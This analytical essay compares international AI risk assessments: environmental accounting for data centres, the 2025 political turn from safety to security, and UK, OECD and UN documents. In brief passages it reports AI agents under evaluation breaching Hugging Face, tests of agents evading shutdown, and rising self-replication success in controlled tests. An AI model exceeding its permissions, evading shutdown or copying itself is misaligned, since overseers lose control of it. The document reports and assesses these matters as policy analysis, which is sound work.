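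The usual remedies may also be less reliable than the objection assumes. Bengio and colleagues say that studies of retraining show mixed results. One alternative they list is slowing AI deployment so that workers have time to adapt. Safety researchers also propose slowing deployment in response to other risks. A government considering such a delay would need evidence about labour markets and AI capabilities together.

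The reply justifies covering jobs in a safety assessment mainly because automation could be rapid and widespread. It is less convincing as a reason to review every change in wages or hiring, which the ILO, IMF and OECD can do with better data. The Safety Report could contribute most by explaining which AI capabilities would put large numbers of workers at risk, and how soon that might happen. It would still need labour economists to judge whether employers would respond by cutting jobs. The case for covering annotators does not depend on how fast automation happens, because their injuries have already occurred and would belong in an assessment of AI's impacts even if no one else lost a job.

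## Energy, water and environmental costs in the assessments

The 2026 Safety Report shortened the section on jobs and dropped the one on the environment. The environment section had been the longest in the 2025 risk chapter, at 11 pages, and Bengio described general-purpose AI there as a moderate but fast-growing contributor to environmental damage.

The UN Panel's report discusses environmental costs briefly, in a section that also covers security. The section's "main takeaway" concerns attacks, alignment and control, and does not mention the environment. A single paragraph further down lists energy, water, greenhouse gases, minerals and electronic waste, and says that the global South suffers disproportionately, but gives no figures. The Panel's members consider the subject an evidence gap because nobody measures and reports these costs in a standard way across the whole life of an AI system.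 They put environmental costs first in their list of planned thematic briefs.

The Panel first published a different brief, on loss of control, on 21 September 2026. It was a response to that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents under evaluation at OpenAI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which announced the brief, does not discuss the environment. UN-backed guidance on AI and climate information followed in November. According to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*, the guidance cites the Panel on how easily AI produces fluent but false text. The Head Topics summary does not mention an environmental brief either.

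A topic linked to catastrophic risk therefore moved ahead of an environmental one. This is only weak evidence that catastrophic risk displaces environmental topics, since the members had always planned to write about pressing issues "as they arise" and a major incident had just occurred. The next full opportunity to cover environmental costs is the annual report, which should be ready for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

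### What can be counted

Electricity use is the easiest environmental impact to measure, because every data centre has a meter. To estimate carbon emissions, an analyst multiplies the electricity used by the emissions from generating each unit, which depend on the fuel. Coal supplies about 30% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide, renewables 27%, natural gas 26% and nuclear power 15%, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in the Los Angeles Times' *AI companies should release environmental impact and commit to clean energy* (2026). If coal emits about 950 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and gas about 450, this mix emits roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

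Companies often report a lower emissions figure by counting the clean power they have bought under contract. The contract may pay for a solar farm in another region while the data centre runs on gas at night. It is legitimate to report either this figure, which reflects the power the company paid for, or an estimate of what the local power stations emitted, but the two measure different things.

Data centres use water mainly in two ways. Many evaporate it on site to cool their machines, and many of the power stations that supply them also evaporate it. An operator can cut its on-site use by installing electric chillers, but these need more electricity, so some of the water use may move to the power station. A company that reports only on-site water would record the switch as an improvement.

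The environmental effects of hardware are harder to trace because mining the minerals, making the chips and disposing of the servers usually happen in different countries. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* explains that electronic waste can release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water, and that the people living near dumps often have little legal protection.

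The annual environmental impact of making hardware also depends on how long the hardware lasts. Suppose making a server emits three tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the operator keeps it for six years, that is half a tonne a year, but if a better chip makes it obsolete after three, it is one tonne a year. Rapid progress in AI probably shortens these lifetimes, an effect that measurements of electricity use don't capture.

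### How much of the electricity is AI

The IEA, an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%. Its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, or almost 3% of the world's electricity, up from about 1.5% in 2024.

RTP's *Centros de dados de IA são um "grande perigo" ambiental, avisa ONU*, a Portuguese news report, gives a lower estimate of 448 TWh for 2025 and attributes its figures to a Harvard University study. That is 37 TWh, or 8%, below the IEA's number for the same year. The gap is small for a worldwide estimate, but it is larger than the annual electricity use of some countries.

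All these totals include data centre work other than AI, such as storing photographs, streaming films and processing payments. The Independent's *UN issues stark warning over environmental impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an estimate that AI accounts for roughly 20% of the total. The estimate is from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a study by UNU-INWEH, the United Nations University's water and environment institute. In 2025, Bengio gave a range of 10–28%. Applying that range to the IEA's total for that year gives 49 to 136 TWh.

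Researchers can't estimate AI's share of electricity use precisely because companies rarely report it separately. One method is to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, how much power each draws and how many hours a day it runs. But the chips also do other work, and some AI runs on ordinary processors. The estimate also depends on what counts as AI. Software that chooses advertisements or recommends videos is AI and uses a lot of electricity, but much of it is task-specific. General-purpose AI, the Safety Report's subject, must therefore account for a smaller share than all AI, but nobody outside the companies can say how much smaller.

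The 20% estimate is for the present, but most of the argument about AI and the environment is about growth. AI probably accounts for a much larger share of the increase than of the total.

### One prompt under several boundaries

In August 2025, Google published an estimate of the environmental impact of answering a typical text prompt in its Gemini apps. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. It also used 0.26 millilitres of water and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. Google's engineers were unusually open about their method and showed that counting only the AI chips while they are working would have given 0.10 Wh.

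The table shows how the answer changes for the same prompt. The first, second, third and fifth rows are Google's. The other two are rough calculations, one using the fuel mix above and the other assuming power stations consume two litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

| What the estimate includes | Result per prompt |
|---|---|
| Electricity for active AI chips only | 0.10 Wh |
| Electricity for whole servers, idle machines and cooling | 0.24 Wh |
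| Water used at the data centre | 0.26 ml |
| Water used at the data centre and the power station | 0.74 ml |
| Carbon, after Google's purchases of clean power | 0.03 g |
| Carbon, at the average fuel mix of data centres | 0.10 g |

Each change of boundary multiplies the result by two or three, so two equally efficient companies could publish accurate figures that differ by that much.

A billion such prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours daily, or about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, which is roughly 0.02% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. The two estimates of that total differ by 8%, about 400 times as much electricity as the prompts would use.

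The small amount of electricity used by text prompts does not make AI's total use negligible. If AI accounts for 20% of the total, it used about 97 TWh, and the billion daily prompts account for less than a thousandth of that. Ten times as many prompts would still account for less than 1%. Either the estimates of AI's share are badly wrong or most of the electricity goes to something other than typical text prompts.

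Google's figure excludes images, video and the training of models, which could explain the difference. Training alone probably can't explain it, because answering users appears to take at least as much energy as training, according to an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI*. If that holds for Gemini, including training would at most double the figure per prompt.

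The median energy use per prompt can be far below the average. In a hypothetical example, 99 short questions use 0.24 Wh each and one long task by an AI agent uses 240 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is 2.64 Wh, 11 times higher. Agents that write software for hours are a growing part of AI use, and their energy use would barely affect a median. AI also runs without anyone typing a prompt, for example when a search engine adds a summary to its results.

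Total energy use can also grow quickly even when each prompt uses little, because the number of prompts can rise faster than efficiency. If the energy per prompt halves while the number of prompts quadruples, total use doubles. Google reported that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Yet the company's data centres used about twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 2020, according to its environmental report.

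The figure per prompt is useful to someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, and it is small enough to be reassuring. A government planning power lines needs to know the total electricity demand and where it will occur.

### Savings elsewhere and the rebound effect

AI may also reduce emissions. Martin Krause, who directs the climate division of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives three examples in Rediff's *AI Offers Climate Solutions But Poses Environmental Risks* (2026): better warnings of floods and storms, help balancing power grids that rely on wind and solar power, and satellite alerts about sources of emissions.

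Only the last two could reduce emissions. A flood warning may save many lives, but it doesn't offset a data centre's carbon emissions.

The IEA's 2025 report contains one of the more careful estimates of how much AI could reduce emissions. If industries widely adopted existing AI applications, they could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. The agency's central projection for emissions from data centres' electricity that year is about 300 million tonnes, so the reductions would exceed those emissions if companies achieved a little over a fifth of the potential. The IEA also warned that such wide adoption was not guaranteed.

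The comparison is also weak because programs that balance power grids are usually task-specific, like the software that reads mammograms. Their savings therefore do little to justify the electricity that frontier models use.

AI can also increase emissions. In 2025, Bengio noted that companies can use it to help extract oil and gas, and the November guidance calls for developers to disclose whether they sell products for that purpose. A calculation of AI's net effect on emissions would have to include the extra fuel, which is even harder to estimate than the savings.

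Making a technology more efficient can also cause a rebound effect, in which people use more of it. If AI makes driving 10% cheaper by finding better routes, some people will drive further, and part of the saving disappears. The same can happen with AI itself, since cheaper answers encourage companies to add it to more products. The UN Panel's members warn that rebound effects may offset gains in efficiency, but they don't estimate their size. In the worst case, total energy use rises despite the efficiency gain. The growth in electricity use at Google's data centres doesn't prove that this happened there, because it might have been as fast or faster without the improvements.

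At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, UN climate chief Simon Stiell said that claims about future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now", according to Sambad English's *UN climate chief urges shift to renewable energy*. He also wanted better efficiency to lower total emissions instead of making room for more growth. This demand about what companies should do with the savings goes beyond the evidence on rebound, but it focuses on total emissions, which are what matter for the climate.

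### Which body should assess the footprint

The first argument for covering the environment in an AI assessment is that a forecast of AI capabilities already contains much of the information needed to forecast electricity use. Developers have improved frontier models largely by scaling up computing power, which needs electricity. Because the Safety Report examines trends in computing power anyway, covering energy takes only one more step and produces a result that energy ministries could use.

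The assessments would also fill a gap that AI researchers are better placed to fill than energy specialists. In 2025, Bengio pointed out that researchers don't know how much computation a given level of capability requires, which makes it difficult to set energy targets for particular models or uses. Similarly, the expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain complained that the UN University study doesn't compare large models with small ones that run on a phone, or medical research with the mass production of entertainment.

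Another argument is that data centres can burden the people who live near them, whether or not those people use AI. Data centres use 1.5% of electricity globally, but they cluster, and in Ireland they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. People near a cluster may pay higher bills or compete with it for water. The Straits Times' *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31* reports that communities were already angry about soaring power bills when Stiell spoke at the conference. Some developers are building gas-fired plants on their own sites to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which puts the pollution next to the same residents. These are present harms with identifiable victims, much like the ones civil-society groups wanted on the agenda at Bletchley.

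Global comparisons can obscure the local effects of data centres' water use. RTP reports that within a few years data centres could consume as much water as everyone in sub-Saharan Africa needs for basic uses in a year. If basic needs are 20 to 50 litres a day for each of 1.3 billion people, that is roughly 10 to 24 cubic kilometres a year. The world withdraws about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, mostly for farming. The comparison makes the global problem sound larger than it is, and a town with a shrinking reservoir cannot use it to assess its own supply.

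The case against covering these costs in AI assessments is that electricity has the same effect on the climate whether or not it is used for AI, and other bodies already study it. The IEA tracks electricity, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the effects of emissions. Both have better data and more experience than a group of AI experts. The remedies also belong mostly to other institutions, because an AI ministry seldom controls energy planning, water management or land-use permits. UN University researchers want governments to include AI infrastructure in all three, according to BusinessGreen's *UN scientists call for responsible AI ecosystem to tackle technology's growing footprint* (2026).

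Many other organisations are also working on AI's environmental impact. In July 2026, three research organisations in Russia, China and India published a white paper, the Nature and People Foundation's *AI and Environment* (2026), with an environmental coalition from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed meeting on internet policy. Another 11 pages in the Safety Report might therefore have repeated what officials could read elsewhere.

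The second case is stronger for carbon, water and permits, where AI makes little difference to the method. It is weaker for AI's present share of data-centre electricity and how fast it will grow, the two numbers those bodies most lack. The growth depends on how capable agents become and how many people use them, both of which an assessment of general-purpose AI has to examine anyway. Two or three pages on computing demand, with a range for the electricity it implies, would cover this. The UN Panel, whose mandate includes "impacts", has a further reason to cover the effects on communities, since an energy agency that measures electricity use may never interview people who live near data centres.

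### What UNEP, the ITU and the Paris coalition asked for

In September 2024, UNEP asked countries to agree on standard ways of measuring AI's environmental effects and to require companies to disclose those effects. It also asked companies to make their algorithms more efficient, recycle water and reuse components.

In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, France, UNEP and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI. Membership was voluntary, and the first members included eleven countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies. The coalition called for common metrics, reporting that covers the whole life cycle of AI, and more research on systems that need fewer resources.

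Later requests were similar. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, adopted its first resolution on the sustainable use of AI. According to Rediff, it encourages governments and others to use AI for the environment and to minimise the damage AI does to it. In June 2026 António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which companies would measure and disclose their carbon, water and land use. He also asked them to commit to renewable electricity for their facilities by 2030.

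Turkey, as host of COP31, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge with the ITU on 16 November. Exame's *COP31 lança pacto por IA sustentável com adesão do Brasil* (2026) lists its four areas:

- efficient data centres that use less water and run on low-carbon power
- responsible development and use across the life cycle, including reuse of materials
- disclosure of resource use and emissions by standard methods
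- money and technology to help developing countries use AI for climate purposes

The pledge is voluntary too. According to RTP, it had 80 endorsements at launch, but only about ten came from countries, and Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had not endorsed it. Head Topics adds that the United States, China and the European Union had not signed. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to a business council that signed, which commits them to less than their own signatures would. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels called the promises vague and said they risked making technology giants look green without requiring them to deal with the effects of their infrastructure.

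These bodies have asked for roughly the same thing for more than two years, and the UN Panel's members still list standard measurement as missing. Disclosure would not help much without agreement on what companies must count. The ITU is to supply the standards for the Antalya pledge, so its engineers may have to decide whether a company must count the water used at power stations and whether contracts for distant solar farms reduce its reported emissions. Until they do, signatories can choose the accounting rules that give the lowest figures.

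## The turn from safety to innovation and security in 2025

The Coalition for Sustainable AI began at the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit is better known because the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its main statement. Within four months, both countries had also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

Two different shifts away from safety were under way in 2025. In the shift from safety to innovation, governments emphasise growth and treat caution mainly as an obstacle. In the shift from safety to security, they keep studying how AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but stop studying social harms such as discrimination. An assessment that followed the innovation shift would probably cover benefits in more detail, while one that followed the security shift would cover fewer kinds of harm. The 2026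 Safety Report looks more like the product of a security shift, though that doesn't show that governments caused the change.

### Two refusals in Paris

The statement was broad. Its signatories' priorities included narrower digital divides, less market concentration, better jobs and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They backed new observatories to study AI's effects on energy and work. They also wanted governments to consider human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

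The signatories of the Paris summit's statement wrote much less about danger. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Paris summit therefore moved away from the Bletchley agenda and towards many of the subjects that civil-society groups had wanted discussed in 2023.

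The list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India and France all signed.

The American vice president had spoken earlier in the summit. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, heavy regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of "ideological bias", and it should create jobs. *The Spectator*'s copy, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* (Vance), opens with his best-known line, that the future of AI won't be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

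Vance's speech was the clearest statement of the shift to innovation, but it also addressed some security concerns. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". Near the end he said that safety concerns don't all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

His main argument was that restrictive regulation would protect established companies from new competitors, and he said that small firms already struggle with the cost of European privacy law. This may be right, but it is a poor reason to study fewer risks. The Safety Report doesn't recommend regulations, and a government that wants few rules still has to know which ones it can safely do without.

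Vance said AI "will never replace human beings", a prediction about jobs that an assessment could examine. A few weeks earlier, Bengio's 2025 edition had treated job losses as a systemic risk.

The United States gave no reason for refusing to sign, according to the *Law Gazette*, a magazine for British lawyers. Vance's speech, the best available guide to the government's thinking, suggests that it refused because it found the text too cautious, but this is an inference. The *Gazette* adds that the two countries apparently had "contrary reasons".

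In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson says Britain didn't sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), replying for the government to a member of the House of Lords, gave the same explanation five months later. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it wasn't refusing to discuss the environment.

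Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. But the government's complaint about security fits the text, which has no passage on national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. That reflects what some businesses wanted, but it isn't evidence of why ministers acted.

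The shift towards innovation extended beyond the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe's approach would emphasise innovation. According to the German broadcaster DW, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also favoured cutting red tape, although he argued in his closing address that people would not trust AI without regulation. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's title before Vance arrived, since the forewords to the 2025 Safety Report, published in January, already used the name "AI Action Summit".

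### What the British institute stopped covering

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the summit ended. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes the institute's focus as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

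Only a month earlier, Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, had written in their foreword to the 2025 edition: "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety: safety brings trust!" Kyle made nearly the same argument when he announced the new name, saying in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that "Security and innovation go hand in hand", because businesses will use AI only if they can trust it.

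He said, among other reasons, that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that its staff are scientists and not politicians, so they should not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". He was partly right, because choosing between definitions of fairness involves a political judgement. But scientists don't have to make that choice to measure how often a model rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups. Deciding how much biological risk is acceptable also requires a political judgement, and nobody proposed that the institute should stop measuring that risk.

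Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a further reason in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was already dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. This division of labour within the ministry probably leaves a gap, because the institute has unusual access to frontier models through its partnerships with developers, and a competition for new solutions does not replace testing those models.

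It is also unclear how much the institute's work changed. Kyle said that it "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". Yet eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute's original goal covered bias and misinformation as well as loss of control. Both accounts could be accurate if the staff had done little work on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* includes Birtwistle among the experts worried by the announcement.

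Alongside catastrophic risks, the institute still covered present harms that were crimes a security agency could investigate. Kyle said many of the dangers he described were "happening right now", and gave the example of criminals who stole $25 million with a live deepfake on a video call. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including sexual images of children. A biased lending model may also break the law, but it doesn't involve an attacker using AI against the public.

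Loss of control also remained a concern. Kyle said that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and cited the 2025 Safety Report's warning that risks could come from the models themselves. His version of security therefore covered more than protection against hostile states and criminals.

The new focus makes public assessments harder to write. Kyle said that the government couldn't discuss the results of some model tests publicly but would share them with allies. The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* made some findings public, but international experts who rely on published research can't use results that only allied governments see.

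### The American institute and the NIST instruction

On 3 June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* reflects the shift toward both innovation and security. Lutnick complains that people have used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI's job still includes testing AI for national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

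The word "demonstrable" could be an important restriction. Testers can measure whether a model finds flaws in software or gives correct advice on handling a pathogen, but they can't demonstrate a global loss of control before it happens. The statement doesn't mention that risk, though the words "such as" leave room for it, and a test of whether an agent evades shutdown could reasonably count as a demonstration.

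Some of CAISI's other tasks are commercial or geopolitical. It must serve as industry's main contact in the government, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden backdoors in foreign AI. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last task is awkward for an evaluator, because evidence that an American model is dangerous could also help a foreign regulator.

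The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, publishes a voluntary framework that many organisations use to manage the risks of AI. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction appears under a heading on free speech and American values, where the plan also calls for the government to buy AI that reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

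*Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. So NIST had little to delete under that part of the instruction. NIST had not finished the revision a year later, and a notice on the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still says that a new version is "in progress".

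The word "bias" causes confusion here. Vance used "ideological bias" to mean AI that favours a political viewpoint or suppresses opinions. The bias section that disappeared from the Safety Report was mainly about unequal treatment of people, for example by race or sex. A government can care strongly about bias in Vance's sense and still want less research on discrimination.

The table compares four texts from 2025. "Not named" means only that the text doesn't mention the subject, which another agency may still cover.

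| Text | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Loss of control | Discrimination | Jobs and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | Not named | Not named | Only through human rights and gender equality | Both named |
| Announcements of the UK AI Security Institute | Named | Named | Expressly left out | Not named as risks |
| Announcement of CAISI | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
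| White House instruction to NIST | Not named | Not named | Remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion | Remove references to climate change |

Britain shifted most clearly towards security, while also promising growth. The United States shifted towards both security and innovation, and went further on innovation. France and the other Paris signatories also emphasised innovation, but they kept social and environmental effects on the agenda. There was no obvious scope for an assessment that would have satisfied all of them.

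### The missing American nominee

The US government had a nominee on the advisory panel for the first full Safety Report. Bengio lists him as Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, which later created CAISI. The 2025 panel had nominees from 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries in the 2026 edition, with only the United States missing.

They don't say why the United States is missing from the list. They introduce the list with "including", so it may be incomplete, but it would be strange to leave out only the United States by accident. The government may have declined to nominate anyone, or may have objected to the project. Either would be consistent with Vance's speech, but that doesn't show that the speech explains the omission.

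Although the United States had no nominee, writers from Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on the 2026 edition, and the big American developers still reviewed it. But the US government lost a formal way to comment on the draft, and the report lost some of its standing in the country where most frontier developers are based.

The American position on the UN Panel also seems to have hardened. The United States let the General Assembly create the Panel by consensus a month after the White House published its plan. In February 2026 it asked for the recorded vote on the Panel's members, but the Assembly still appointed them.

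The vote came too late to affect the Panel's mandate. The UN still produced a broad assessment, whatever pressure the United States applied.

### What India and Britain wrote for New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley summit had used "Safety" in its title and the Paris summit "Action". "Impact", like "impacts" in the UN mandate, makes it easier to discuss access and development than "Safety" did.

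Ministers from Britain and India each wrote a foreword to the edition that Bengio and colleagues released before the summit. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, names no specific risk. He writes that a shared understanding of AI will "build trust, enable adoption" and help deliver prosperity. The word "safety" appears in his foreword only in the report's title and his job title. He praises the AI Security Institute and hopes that cooperation will bring "security, opportunity and growth".

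Ashwini Vaishnaw, his Indian counterpart, uses the word more freely. He calls safety and security "critical priorities" and mentions tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a given level of capability. He also connects safety in the global South with inclusion, access to computing power, institutions that are ready for AI, and responsibly open models.

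Britain had thus moved towards the word "security", while India kept "safety" and broadened its meaning. By Vaishnaw's definition, a country that can't afford the computing power to test a model has a safety problem. This definition would be a reason to keep the R&D divide in the Safety Report, but the risk chapter of the edition he introduced no longer had a section on it.

Forewords are ceremonial, and ministers often use them to promote existing policy. These two are reasonable evidence of how each government wanted people to see the report, but weak evidence of what either asked the writers to include.

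### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

In September 2026, after AI agents breached Hugging Face that summer, the White House addressed the dangers of advanced AI more directly. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and for years it was safety researchers who warned governments about it.

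The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so he had not abandoned the emphasis on innovation.

Those three measures are procedures, and their effect depends on what the companies and auditors choose to examine. An auditor could check only whether agents stay within their permissions, or also check whether a model discriminates against job applicants. The name of the accord suggests the narrower check. The audits could help the international assessments, which depend heavily on what developers disclose, but only if somebody publishes the results.

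Four days before the accord, the United States had announced a dialogue with China after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the dialogue includes a channel for AI incidents. The American account calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Chinese name could cover a wider range of subjects.

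A channel for reporting incidents suits emergencies that cross borders, such as an AI agent attacking computers in another country. It is much less suited to a slow loss of entry-level jobs or a lending model that has treated one group unfairly for years, because neither produces a sudden event that one government needs to report to another.

In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the National Intelligence Director, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). His appointment shows how closely the government now connects AI with national security. The turn of 2025 had partly reversed by then. The White House was again talking about severe risks from future AI, but the measures it announced did not cover the social harms that it had told NIST to remove.

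### Did politics narrow the Safety Report?

The timing is the best evidence that politics influenced the report. Planning for the 2026 edition began in the same month as Vance's speech and the renaming of the British institute, and ended in the month the American plan came out. Bengio and colleagues also list nine of the institute's staff in the report's secretariat.

The content fits British priorities fairly well. In Munich, Kyle described the institute's subject as "the most serious emerging risks", and "emerging risks" became the 2026 edition's term for its focus. The phrase is too common to show that the writers took it from him. The 2026 edition also moved deepfakes to a section on criminal activity, which is better evidence of British influence because the institute had made criminal misuse one of its priorities between the two editions.

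However, no document shows a minister or official asking for the removal of bias, privacy or any other topic. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the British government had agreed to give the writers "complete independence", and the 2026 team also states that it had full discretion over the content. These statements don't rule out informal influence, because writers may anticipate what a sponsor wants without being asked. Such influence leaves few traces, but the lack of evidence for it is not a reason to think it occurred.

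American pressure explains the report's content less well. A report written to satisfy the White House would probably have dropped labour markets, since Vance had said publicly that AI would not replace people. It would also have covered manipulation cautiously, as the subject closest to misinformation. Both subjects kept their sections, and the one on manipulation grew. If the organisers narrowed the scope to keep the United States involved, they failed, because the American nominee is missing anyway.

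Bengio and colleagues give the rival explanation, a division of labour with the UN Panel. This idea was already in the Bletchley commission, before the political turn. The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN Panel and asked for "complementarity and avoiding duplication".

Of the 29 countries listed on the report's 2026 advisory panel, 24 had signed the Paris summit statement, so most governments with nominees had publicly supported work on jobs, market concentration and the environment just as planning for the edition began. They are unlikely to have demanded that experts ignore these subjects, but they could easily have preferred to leave some of them to the new UN body. A summit statement is easy to sign, however, and may not reflect what a country's nominee said in a meeting.

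A division of labour between the Safety Report and the UN Panel doesn't explain everything either, because the Panel did not yet exist during the planning phase. The Safety Report also continued to cover labour markets, even though they are an obvious subject for a panel on AI's social effects.

The two explanations can also both be true. Kyle, for example, narrowed the institute's focus for political reasons and defended the change in his letter to Onwurah by saying that others were handling bias. Officials who wanted the Safety Report to concentrate on security could have pointed to the future UN Panel in the same way. The division of labour is better supported by the documents, while British influence on how the work was divided is plausible but unproven. The case for American influence is the weakest of the three.

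Records showing what governments and others told the organisers during the consultation, and when and why the American nominee left, would help to settle the question. The next edition will also provide evidence, because the UN Panel's first report gave bias and privacy little space. If the organisers narrowed the Safety Report only to avoid duplication, they now have a reason to bring those subjects back.

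## The UK, OECD, UN and Safety Report documents side by side

The less officials can find about bias and privacy elsewhere, the more they need the Safety Report to cover them again. Two British documents and one from the OECD cover some of the same topics.

### The two UK documents

The UK government published its discussion paper *Frontier AI* the week before the Bletchley summit. The paper drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, so outsiders cannot check all of the evidence. GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts for an annex on future risks.

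The paper covers frontier AI and excludes AlphaFold as "narrow", although the Safety Report later counted AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. The paper does not keep strictly to frontier AI. Its passage on biological weapons discusses AlphaFold2 and similar tools, because a chatbot can make them easier to use. Its evidence on loss of control includes medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients.

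The UK discussion paper "Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" covers a wider range of harms than the summit's reputation would suggest, with sections on jobs and bias as well as on cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. It acknowledges that many experts think loss of control very unlikely, and that some think the subject distracts from present harms. It mentions benefits mainly in the introduction, which calls a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk" because it would permanently deny people those benefits. It does not discuss the electricity or water that AI uses.

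The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarises two years of the institute's own research on more than 30 AI systems, mostly language models. The institute tested the systems' skills in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, their ability to work autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards. It also studied some effects on society, such as persuasion. The institute warns that the report is not a comprehensive review of the literature, so subjects it didn't study are unlikely to appear, even if other researchers have published a lot about them.

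Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60%. The staff found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, and the UK government (2025) stresses that these are "controlled tests, not real-world use".

### The OECD's ten benefits and ten risks

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) is the most symmetrical of the group, listing ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress and better forecasting. The risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power, and worse inequality and poverty. The policies include clearer liability rules and "red lines" that AI must not cross.

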